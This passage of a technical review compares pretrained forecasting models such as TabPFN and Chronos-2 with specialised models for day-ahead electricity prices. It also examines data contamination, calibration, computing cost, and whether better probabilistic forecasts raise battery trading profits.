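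Tabular models work with rows and columns instead. For TabPFN, each row is a past day, with columns for earlier prices, load and renewable forecasts, and fuel prices, plus one for the price to predict. The forecaster adds a row for tomorrow with the price missing, and the model returns a probability for each of many price ranges.

TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial tables. They generated each table from a random set of relationships, hid some of the answers and adjusted the network until it predicted them well. This training teaches the network to approximate

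p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | D) dθ,

where y is tomorrow's price, x tomorrow's inputs, D the past days and θ one possible relationship between inputs and price. Suppose only two relationships are possible: an extra gigawatt of wind lowers the price by either 2 or 6 EUR/MWh. If the past days make the first three times as likely as the second, they get weights of 75% and 25%. With 10 GW of extra wind, the forecast then gives a 75% chance that wind lowers the price by 20 EUR/MWh and a 25% chance that it lowers it by 60. An ordinary regression would choose a single coefficient and leave out this uncertainty. The approximation is only useful, however, if the artificial tables include relationships similar to those in the electricity market.

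The table shows the main models in Lipiecki and Weron's comparison.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Pretraining data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | Real and synthetic | 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 200 million | Real and synthetic | 9 quantiles, from 10% to 90% |
| Moirai-2 | Salesforce | 11 million | Real and synthetic | 9 quantiles, from 10% to 90% |
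| TabPFN-3 | Prior Labs | 58 million | Synthetic | Probabilities of price ranges |
| Mitra | Amazon | 72 million | Synthetic | Expected price only |

DDNN-JSU, by comparison, has about 0.4 million parameters. Moirai-2 cannot use outside inputs. TimesFM-2.5 can use them only through a separate linear regression, which relates the model's past errors to load and other inputs and then adds a correction to the forecast. Mitra needs postprocessing to produce a distribution.

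### Eighth place on the 2014 data

The best pretrained model on the competition data was TOTO 1.0, which ranked eighth in Pan and Ezzat's list with a rating of 63.5%. Five contest entries ranked higher, as did two neural networks that Pan and Ezzat trained themselves, TiDE (68.1%) and TSMixer (66.3%).

Eighth place is probably too high for TOTO. The contest ratings give more weight to later tasks, but the models' ratings are plain averages of the 12 scores. TOTO would come eleventh, with a rating of 61.2%, if its scores were weighted as in the contest, and ninth if everyone's ratings were plain averages. The contestants were also scored on 99 quantiles, including the extreme ones, whereas the models were scored on only nine, from 10% to 90%.

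Even at 61.2%, TOTO would rank ahead of 7 of the 15 listed entries, although it used no load forecasts and had no training on the market. Twelve days are too few for a precise ranking, but enough to show that a pretrained model can produce a reasonable forecast with very little work.

### American prices in 2025

The second test in Pan and Ezzat's study is more informative because it covers a full year. The strongest specialised model was CING-LEAR, which Ezzat helped develop. It is a regression with a group LASSO penalty, which keeps or drops whole groups of coefficients. The table gives the average pinball loss over nine quantiles for all hours, the loss for the 1% and 99% quantiles, and the nine-quantile loss in spike hours, again the most extreme 10%. All the pretrained models shown use outside inputs.

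| Model | All hours | 1% quantile | 99% quantile | Spike hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Chronos 2 and CING-LEAR | 1.541 | 0.151 | 0.183 | 2.851 |
| Chronos 2 (pretrained) | 1.631 | 0.163 | 0.204 | 3.058 |
| CING-LEAR | 1.664 | 0.180 | 0.198 | 3.057 |
| TabPFN-TS (pretrained) | 1.787 | 0.178 | 0.205 | 3.436 |
| Neural network for electricity prices | 1.943 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 3.577 |
| TOTO 1.0 (pretrained) | 1.955 | 0.236 | 0.319 | 4.076 |
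| Auto-ARIMA | 1.960 | 22.972 | 0.590 | 3.641 |
| LEAR | 1.987 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 4.068 |
| TiDE | 2.357 | 0.291 | 0.342 | 3.623 |

Chronos 2 was 2% better than CING-LEAR overall. Pan and Ezzat tested statistical significance only for the effect of outside inputs, so this lead could be due to chance. In spike hours the two models were tied, and CING-LEAR was slightly better for the 99% quantile.

Averaging the two models' forecasts lowered the loss by 5.5% compared with Chronos 2 alone and improved the forecasts in both tails and in spike hours, so the models seem to make different errors. But Pan and Ezzat chose this pair because both had done well in the test year, and a forecaster at the start of 2025 could not have known which two models to average.

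The choice of regression mattered as much as pretraining did. CING-LEAR's loss was 16% lower than that of ordinary LEAR, which did worse than most of the pretrained models. Chronos 2 had an 18% advantage over LEAR, and someone who compared only those two models might have credited all of it to pretraining.

The models also differ in the tails in ways that the average over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% does not show. TOTO was slightly better than LEAR on average, but its loss for the 99% quantile was 42% higher. Auto-ARIMA, a standard time-series model, had almost the same average loss as TOTO, but its loss was 23 for the 1% quantile, about a hundred times the usual value, and 26 for the 5% quantile. Losses this large just outside the 10% to 90% range suggest a fault in how the software calculated the lower quantiles.

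Most of the better models had about twice as much loss in spike hours as in other hours. TiDE's loss rose by only 64%, but its forecasts were already poor in ordinary hours and were still 18% worse than Chronos 2's during spikes.

### Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025

In September 2026, Lipiecki and Weron published a longer test, with nine pretrained models in three markets over five years. Their specialised benchmarks were DDNN-JSU and LEAR with conformal prediction. The table gives the CRPS on the full scale, in EUR/MWh.

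| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 |
| TabPFN-2 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 8.29 |
| DDNN-JSU | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2-synth | 11.53 | 10.62 | 9.66 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Mitra, conformal prediction | 12.08 | 11.33 | 9.66 |
| LEAR, conformal prediction | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| Chronos-2-small | 12.65 | 11.00 | 10.06 |
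| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

Only the three TabPFN models beat both benchmarks in every market. TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% lower than DDNN-JSU's, and the improvements were significant at the 1% level. Chronos-2 and its synthetic-data version beat DDNN-JSU significantly in Poland but not in Germany or Spain.

The comparison of TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3 with DDNN-JSU is unusually fair because all three used the same inputs from the same 1,449 days, so extra information cannot explain the difference in their results. Retuning DDNN-JSU every year also seems to have helped it, because it beat LEAR here but did not in the earlier German test of 2021 to 2023, when it used old settings.

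LEAR could have been a stronger benchmark. In the earlier test, averaging three postprocessing methods instead of using conformal prediction alone lowered its German CRPS by 6% to 10% between 2021 and 2023. A similar improvement here would lower LEAR's German CRPS to about 11.0 to 11.5, still well above TabPFN-3's 9.15.

TabPFN-2 and Moirai-2 both have about 11 million parameters, but TabPFN-2's German CRPS was 41% lower, so size does not explain the ranking. Moirai-2 had no load or renewable forecasts, which is a serious disadvantage in Germany. Training on synthetic tables is not enough to explain the ranking either, since Mitra was also trained on them and its median forecast had a German mean absolute error of 15.69, compared with 12.62 for TabPFN-2. Mitra's context was shorter, at 1,085 days, because the conformal step needed a year of past errors.

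TabPFN-3 improved on TabPFN-2 mainly in how it described uncertainty. In Germany their mean absolute errors were almost equal (12.59 and 12.62), but TabPFN-3's CRPS was 4% lower. In Spain TabPFN-2 had the lower absolute error and TabPFN-3 the lower CRPS.

The five-year averages give most weight to periods with large errors, especially the 2022 crisis. Lipiecki and Weron reported no coverage figures, so the calibration of the forecasts is unknown. Some of their archived wind and solar forecasts may have appeared after the auction closed, which would favour the models that use such inputs best. TabPFN's lower CRPS did not always lead to higher battery profits.

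### Test prices in the pretraining data

A pretrained model has an unfair advantage if its developers trained it on the test prices, a problem called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for the 2014 competition data because the data have been widely available for years and developers often do not disclose all their training data.

Contamination can also be indirect. A model trained on gas prices or Dutch electricity prices from 2022 has learned from the energy crisis even if its training data contained no German electricity prices. A forecaster in 2021 could not have had such a model.

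Pan and Ezzat chose prices from 2025 to reduce this risk. According to their developers, the real data used to train Chronos 2 and TimesFM 2.5 are from before 2025, and TabPFN-TS was trained on synthetic data. TOTO's developers don't say what period their private training data cover, but they documented the model before 2025. TOTO was the best pretrained model on the 2014 data but one of the weaker ones on the 2025 data. This would be consistent with contamination of the 2014 test, but it is weak evidence because TOTO's lead in 2014 was less than one percentage point over 12 days.

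Comparing Amazon's two large versions of Chronos-2 is a better check for contamination. They have the same number of parameters, but Chronos-2-synth learned only from synthetic data and cannot have memorised any real prices. If contamination had greatly helped the ordinary version, that version should have been clearly more accurate. In Lipiecki and Weron's test, the ordinary version was 2% worse in Germany, 1% worse in Poland and 2% better in Spain. Lettner and colleagues note that the training data for the original Chronos included Spanish electricity prices, but a 2% difference in one market could have many other causes.

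TabPFN's success is therefore hard to attribute to memorised prices. Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 in May 2026, after the test period ended, so hindsight may still have helped the company choose between designs. Any such benefit was probably small, because TabPFN-2, from January 2025, was nearly as accurate.

Some models are unsuitable for a long historical test because their training data overlaps with the test period. Lipiecki and Weron left PriceFM out of their comparison because it was trained on prices from 38 European bidding zones up to 2024. Live tests such as EnergyBench avoid this problem because forecasts are due before the prices exist.

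### Calibration and computing cost in Germany

Lettner and colleagues asked whether pretrained models justify the computing they require. They forecast German prices in 2024 with Moirai and ChronosX, a version of Chronos that can use outside inputs, and compared them with the much smaller NHITS network and its quantile regression stage.

Without further training, the three sizes of Chronos had a CRPS between 15.76 and 16.25. This was slightly better than the tuned versions of NHITS, which scored between 16.57 and 17.07, even though NHITS was built for German prices and Chronos had not been trained on them. Further training on German data (fine-tuning) improved the CRPS of the small version of ChronosX to 13.86.

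In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on 14 neighbouring bidding zones and about a month of German data. The table compares the expected calibration error and the energy used for training in the two settings, for models given only past prices and calendar inputs.

| Model | Parameters | German data: CRPS | Calibration error | Energy (kWh) | Neighbouring zones: CRPS | Calibration error | Energy (kWh) |
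|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS | about 0.1 million | 16.96 | 0.112 | 0.89 | 13.60 | 0.062 | 1.21 |
| ChronosX, small | 46 million | 13.86 | 0.076 | 0.49 | 13.64 | 0.079 | 6.92 |
| Moirai, base | 91 million | 14.22 | 0.042 | 0.37 | 16.59 | 0.132 | 10.41 |

With German data alone, the pretrained models were more accurate, better calibrated and took less computation to train. When data from the neighbouring zones was added, NHITS matched ChronosX and had the lowest calibration error, while Moirai's calibration error tripled.

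The calibration results reflect the whole forecasting method, not just the neural network. The quantile regression used with NHITS learns from forecast errors on separate data, while ChronosX and Moirai have no such step. A similar correction might improve them too. Even the best of the six results, Moirai's 0.042, means that its quantiles were off by about four percentage points on average.

At 60 EUR/MWh, the 10.41 kWh for one Moirai training run would cost about 62 cents. That is negligible for a single run but adds up for a company that retrains often in many markets, and the hardware costs far more than the electricity. Pretraining uses additional electricity, roughly 200 kWh for the largest Chronos model according to Lettner and colleagues, but the developers do it once and all users share the result.

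NHITS needs about a million arithmetic operations to forecast a day's distribution and Moirai needs about a billion. ChronosX needs about 100 billion because it generates many price paths one hour at a time. These differences hardly matter for a single daily auction.

Lettner and colleagues trained each model only once per setting, so they treat CRPS differences below about 0.5 as ties. They did not test LEAR or DDNN-JSU. Lipiecki and Uniejewski's isotonic QRA had a CRPS of about 14.96 on the full scale for the same market and year, so the fine-tuned pretrained models look competitive. This comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their data differently.

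### Why the three rankings differ

The three 2026 studies seem to disagree about which pretrained model is best and whether it beats a specialised one. Differences in their set-ups could explain much of the disagreement.

| | Pan and Ezzat | Lipiecki and Weron | Lettner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | United States, 2025 | Germany, Poland and Spain, 2021 to 2025 | Germany, 2024 |
| Context for pretrained models | 2,048 hours (about 85 days) | 1,449 days for most models | 168 hours |
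| Load for the delivery day | Included | Official forecasts | None, or the value from a week earlier |
| Best specialised model | CING-LEAR | DDNN-JSU | NHITS with quantile regression |
| Best pretrained model | Chronos 2 | TabPFN-3 | ChronosX, after fine-tuning |

Inputs probably matter most. Chronos-2 beat TabPFN-TS in the American test, but the TabPFN models clearly beat Chronos-2 in the European one. The American test used an older version of TabPFN-TS and gave it only 85 days of history. The European test gave the TabPFN models four years of data, with the previous day's prices for other hours as separate inputs. Chronos-2 received an ordinary hourly series in the American test but 24 daily series, one for each hour, in the European test. Its developers may not have trained it much on data arranged this way.

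The missing load forecasts also limit what Lettner and colleagues' study can show about outside inputs. Last week's load at the same hour is a poor predictor of load on an unexpectedly cold day, so it is not surprising that adding such inputs did not help ChronosX. Moirai became much worse with them, which suggests that it used them badly. Without good load and wind forecasts, a model that recognises patterns in past prices has an advantage that it may lose in the real auction.

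A model's ranking can change with market conditions. The European test includes the 2022 crisis, when a model that uses the latest data each day may have had an advantage. But DDNN-JSU was also retrained daily over the same 1,449 days, so daily updating alone cannot explain TabPFN's lead. The American and German tests cover one year each and provide little evidence of how the models would perform in a crisis.

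Weak benchmarks can make pretraining look more useful than it is. In the American test, CING-LEAR's loss was 14% lower than the specialised neural network's, about the same as TabPFN-3's advantage over DDNN-JSU in Europe. A better regression might therefore match TabPFN-3, although the networks and markets differ. The European study did not include CING-LEAR, and the American one did not include TabPFN-3 or DDNN-JSU.

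Earlier tests fit this explanation. Lipiecki and Weron describe a 2025 study in which Hornek and colleagues compared point forecasts from six pretrained models, given no outside inputs, in five European markets. None significantly beat a simple method that splits prices into a trend and repeating daily and weekly patterns. Marchesi and colleagues found that an earlier version of Moirai, used without fine-tuning, was generally less accurate than the distributional network and that outside inputs helped it little.

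A forecaster can combine the two approaches. Chronos 2 and CING-LEAR did better together than either did alone, and TabPFN could be combined with DDNN-JSU or LEAR in the same way. Lipiecki and Weron compare only separate models, so their results don't show how much such a combination would improve TabPFN-3's accuracy in Europe.

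## Whether better distributions earn more in trading

### Turning quantiles into bids

A battery operator has to choose which hours to trade in and which prices to accept. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* proposed using median forecasts for the first choice and outer quantiles for the second. Lipiecki and Weron use a version with three steps:

1. For every pair of hours, with buying before selling, calculate the expected profit from the median forecasts: η × selling price − buying price / η − C. Here η is the efficiency of charging and of discharging, and C is the cost of one cycle.
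2. Take the pair with the highest expected profit, and stay out of the market if that profit is not positive.
3. Choose a prediction interval. Bid to buy at no more than its upper end in the buying hour, and offer to sell at no less than its lower end in the selling hour.

Take an invented day and a 1 MWh battery with η = 0.95 and C = 25 euros. The forecast for 14:00 is normal with a mean of 30 EUR/MWh and a standard deviation of 15. For 20:00 the mean is 110 and the standard deviation 25. The battery must buy 1/0.95 = 1.05 MWh to store 1 MWh, and it can sell only 0.95 MWh of that. The expected profit is

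0.95 × 110 − 30/0.95 − 25 = 48 euros.

With a 50% interval, the operator bids up to 40 EUR/MWh at 14:00 and asks for at least 93 at 20:00. If the prices are 38 and 105, both orders succeed and the operator earns 35 euros.

If the forecaster is overconfident and halves both standard deviations, the limits become 35 and 102. The buy order then fails at 38, and the operator misses the 35 euros. If the two orders are linked, so that both succeed or neither does, the operator loses nothing more. If they are not linked, the sell order still succeeds at 105, and the operator delivers energy held in reserve and has to replace it the next day at any price. If that price is 95, the trade loses 25 euros. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, simulate unlinked orders of this kind with a 2.5 MWh battery that trades 1 MWh at a time,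 so it has spare capacity for such mismatches.

Overconfidence can also cause losses when an operator trades only if a loss is unlikely. Suppose a trade has an expected profit of 10 euros and a true standard deviation of 30 euros, which makes the chance of a loss 37%. A forecaster who halves the standard deviation estimates that chance at 25%, so an operator who accepts at most a 30% chance of a loss makes a trade they would otherwise have rejected.

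Unlimited bids are always executed, whatever the price. On a day when the 14:00 price jumps to 80 and the evening price is only 100, they lose 14 euros, while the limit orders would have prevented the trade. But limits also prevent many profitable trades.

### Why an exaggerated distribution can earn more

Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, express the expected profit of linked limit orders as the probability that both orders succeed times the average profit when they do. Widening the forecast makes success more likely but lowers that average profit. The table applies this to the invented day, using a 50% interval and assuming independent prices.

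| Forecast spread | Both orders succeed | Average profit per accepted trade (euros) | Average profit per day (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true spread | 40% | 72 | 29 |
| True spread | 56% | 65 | 36 |
| Twice the true spread | 83% | 55 | 46 |
| No limits | 100% | 48 | 48 |

The forecaster who doubles the true spread earns 25% more than one who reports the true spread. Profit from this strategy is therefore not a proper score, and ranking models by it can favor miscalibrated ones. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations, exaggerating the spread raised profits when the gap between the two expected prices was large and volatility was low. When the gap was small and volatility was high, it could reduce profits because the extra trades included more losing ones.

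With a correlation of 0.7 between the hours, the honest forecaster's orders would both succeed on about 51% of days instead of 56%. The limit orders also treat each hour separately, so they cannot take advantage of the lower income risk that a positive correlation brings.

The EPEX SPOT exchange offers linked orders, called loop bids. But Hirsch and Ziel point out that the exchange accepts a real loop bid based on the pair's total cash flow, not on a separate limit for each hour. On the invented day, prices of 45 and 130 would earn 51 euros, but the simulated strategy would not trade because 45 is above the buying limit. With a real loop bid, the operator could in principle ask only that the pair cover its costs, which requires no outer quantiles.

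### Five years of battery trading in three markets

Lipiecki and Weron simulated linked orders for a 1 MWh battery in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, with the efficiency and cycle cost of the example above. The table gives total profits in thousands of euros for unlimited bids and for five interval widths. Wider intervals mean looser limits, which Lipiecki and Weron interpret as a greater appetite for risk. TabPFN-TS-3 is the version of TabPFN-3 that generates extra time-series features.

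| Market and model | Unlimited | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, TabPFN-TS-3 | 132.7 | 125.9 | 114.7 | 106.0 | 94.9 | 85.4 |
| Germany, TabPFN-3 | 131.9 | 121.0 | 108.7 | 99.0 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| Germany, DDNN-JSU | 130.4 | 122.8 | 114.2 | 104.5 | 95.8 | 86.1 |
| Poland, TabPFN-TS-3 | 106.1 | 101.4 | 94.0 | 87.7 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| Poland, TabPFN-3 | 106.7 | 100.5 | 91.5 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
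| Poland, DDNN-JSU | 104.1 | 98.7 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 73.7 |
| Spain, TabPFN-TS-3 | 64.6 | 61.2 | 56.6 | 51.7 | 47.2 | 42.2 |
| Spain, TabPFN-3 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 49.0 | 44.6 | 39.6 |
| Spain, DDNN-JSU | 63.2 | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 49.9 | 46.7 |

A TabPFN model earned the most with unlimited bids and with the loosest limits. DDNN-JSU earned the most with the two tightest limits in every market. In Spain, it also earned the most with the 70% and 80% intervals. TabPFN-TS-3 earned more than TabPFN-3 with every interval, even though TabPFN-3 had a lower CRPS. Some gaps are tiny. In Poland, the top two models' earnings with the 70% interval differed by 218 euros over five years.

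Lipiecki and Weron give no firm reason for DDNN-JSU's advantage, though they note that total profit depends on both the number of trades and the profit per trade. Better calibration may be one reason. With the 80% interval in Germany, DDNN-JSU completed 1,346 trades, about 79% of those it would have made with unlimited bids and close to the 80% expected from calibrated forecasts. TabPFN-3 completed fewer, possibly because its intervals were somewhat too narrow in the hours it traded. Coverage figures for those hours would show whether they were.

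All the models, including those not shown here, earned the most with unlimited bids, which use only the median forecasts. For DDNN-JSU in Germany, the 80% limits blocked about 350 trades that would have earned about 46 euros each on average. But the limits prevented some large losses and raised the average profit per completed trade.

Large differences in accuracy had only a small effect on the profit from unlimited bids. In Germany, Moirai-2's CRPS was 77% higher than TabPFN-3's, but its profit was only 8% lower. The best model in each market earned 92% of the profit available with perfect foresight in Germany, 86% in Poland and 83% in Spain.

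### Earlier gains over point forecasts

Earlier results looked more favourable to probabilistic forecasts. Nitka and Weron cite a 2021 study of the Polish market by Bartosz Uniejewski and Rafał Weron, in which quantile-based bidding earned 5% to 19% more than a strategy based on point forecasts. In that study, orders rejected in the day-ahead auction went to the balancing market and could still earn money, whereas Lipiecki and Weron's linked orders earn nothing if rejected.

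Studies also measure success differently. Maciejowska and colleagues found that quantile-based strategies earned more per megawatt-hour than unlimited bids but traded less, so total profits could still be lower. Such strategies suit an operator whose battery wears out with use.

*From electricity prices to profits* instead simulates whole days of prices, calculates the battery's profit on each simulated day for every pair of hours, and picks the pair with the highest median profit. The operator then places unlimited bids unless the probability of a loss is too high. The best method, multiple split, repeatedly divides the past year at random into days for fitting the model and days for collecting errors. It then adds each day's 24 errors as a set to the new forecast, which preserves the dependence between hours.

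With no operating cost, this method earned about as much as a point forecast between 2022 and 2024. With an operating cost of 40 EUR/MWh, it raised profits from 83.0% to 85.5% of the perfect-foresight level in Germany, and from 61.4% to 67.0% in Spain. Profits therefore rose by 3% and 9%, or roughly 1,600 and 1,400 euros over three years for a 1 MWh battery. The method also reduced losses on bad days, raising the 5th percentile of daily results in Germany from −21.77 to −13.82 euros.

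These gains are probably overstated, because the study reports them for the loss threshold that earned the most in the test period. An operator would have had to choose the threshold in advance, and the point forecast had no such setting to tune.

### Does the lowest CRPS give the best bids?

The same study contains a clear case in which a better distribution does not earn more. The table shows four methods on German prices, all but the first averaged over several estimation windows. The CRPS is on the full scale, and the last column assumes a cost of 40 EUR/MWh.

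| Method | CRPS of hourly prices | CRPS of battery profits | Share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from the fitting data | 18.67 | 15.67 | 83.8% |
| Historical simulation | 16.74 | 15.49 | 81.4% |
| QRM | 16.23 | 16.08 | 81.0% |
| Multiple split | 16.42 | 14.32 | 85.5% |

QRM had the best hourly forecasts but earned the least. It produces a separate distribution for each hour, and these had to be combined as if the hours were independent, which made the profit forecasts too uncertain. The other three methods add errors from whole days. Even the crudest of them earned more than QRM, although its hourly intervals were too narrow.

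Nitka and Weron examined this directly for combinations of neural networks and LEAR in 2019 and 2020. The combination with the lowest CRPS, which used learned weights, earned less than the same models with equal weights. They suspect this was because it forecast the lowest few percentiles less well during the first Covid-19 lockdowns. But equal weights had their clearest advantage with narrower intervals. A 50% interval runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile, so the lowest percentiles cannot directly explain the advantage there.

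Nitka and Weron's benchmarks also show how much a strategy's percentage score depends on the scale. Perfect foresight would have earned 13,587 euros, and always buying at one fixed hour and selling at another, both chosen in hindsight, would have earned 8,048. That is 59% of the maximum, but they report it as 84% because they measure from the worst possible result, a loss of 21,425 euros.

Serafin and Uniejewski chose among nine models each day, using different measures of how their German forecasts had performed over the previous 30 days. Choosing by the average pinball loss over all hours and quantiles earned less per megawatt-hour than choosing by how often both of the battery's orders would have been accepted. The orders were not linked, so if only one was accepted, the operator had to trade later at any price. This may explain why the acceptance rate mattered so much. In other settings,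 choosing by acceptance rate could favour needlessly wide forecasts.

For point forecasts, *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation between improvements in accuracy and improvements in profit per trade in Germany. The correlation was more visible in the Iberian and New England markets.

More accurate distributions sometimes earn more. When Hirsch and Ziel chose trades for the highest expected profit, the models with the best CRPS earned the most. When they instead maximised the average result in the worst 10% of simulated cases, a LEAR model with resampled errors earned the most, although its CRPS was 26% higher than the best model's. It earned more because it underestimated risk. Its profits fell below its own 10% quantile about 32% of the time, so a cautious operator using it would have taken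 far more risk than intended.

### Why score and profit diverge

A day's CRPS is an average over 99 percentiles for each of 24 hours, but the limit-order strategy uses only the 24 medians to choose the hours and two other quantiles to set the limits. Improving any of the remaining quantiles therefore lowers the CRPS without changing the bids.

Choosing which hours to trade depends mainly on how they rank by price. A forecast that is 20 EUR/MWh too high in all 24 hours has a poor CRPS but still gives the right cheapest and most expensive hours. With unlimited bids, the battery therefore usually earns as much as it would with a perfect forecast. With limit orders, the error matters because a sell order with a limit 20 EUR/MWh too high will often go unfilled.

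Ranking the hours in the wrong order can also cost little. If 19:00 clears at 112 EUR/MWh and 20:00 at 110, choosing the wrong one costs less than 2 euros. This helps explain why Moirai-2 lost so little profit. Choosing the right hours is harder when a battery needs several hours to charge. Hirsch and Ziel construct forecasts that identify the two best hours but get the others wrong. These forecasts are perfect for a one-hour battery but perform badly for a four-hour battery.

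Whether better forecasts earn more also depends on the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* describes a method that forecast better than its benchmarks in four markets but earned more in only two, the German market and PJM in the United States. In the other two, the Nordic and Iberian markets, the average gap was half as large.

### What the simulations leave out

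A 1 MWh battery hardly affects the price, but a large fleet of batteries can move it noticeably. Suppose an extra gigawatt of demand raises the price by 4 EUR/MWh at midday, and an extra gigawatt of supply lowers it by 16 EUR/MWh in the evening. A 500 MW fleet then pays 2 EUR/MWh more and receives 8 EUR/MWh less, which removes about a fifth of the 48 euros in the invented trade. Operators with similar forecasts would also tend to choose the same hours.

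Fees can matter more than the choice of model. *From electricity prices to profits* uses a cost of 40 EUR/MWh to represent the average German grid fee for energy-intensive industry in 2024. Even with perfect foresight, this cost cuts profits by 38% in Germany and 60% in Spain. The study does not model battery wear. Lipiecki and Weron's cost of 25 euros per cycle covers wear, maintenance and investment, but not grid fees. Including investment may make the simulated operator too cautious, since that money is spent whether or not the battery runs.

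Both studies allow at most one charge and discharge a day and use hourly prices. Since October 2025, battery operators have been able to trade individual quarter-hours instead. They can also correct their day-ahead positions in the intraday market or sell balancing services. How much capacity to hold back for these later trades depends on the joint distribution of day-ahead and later prices.
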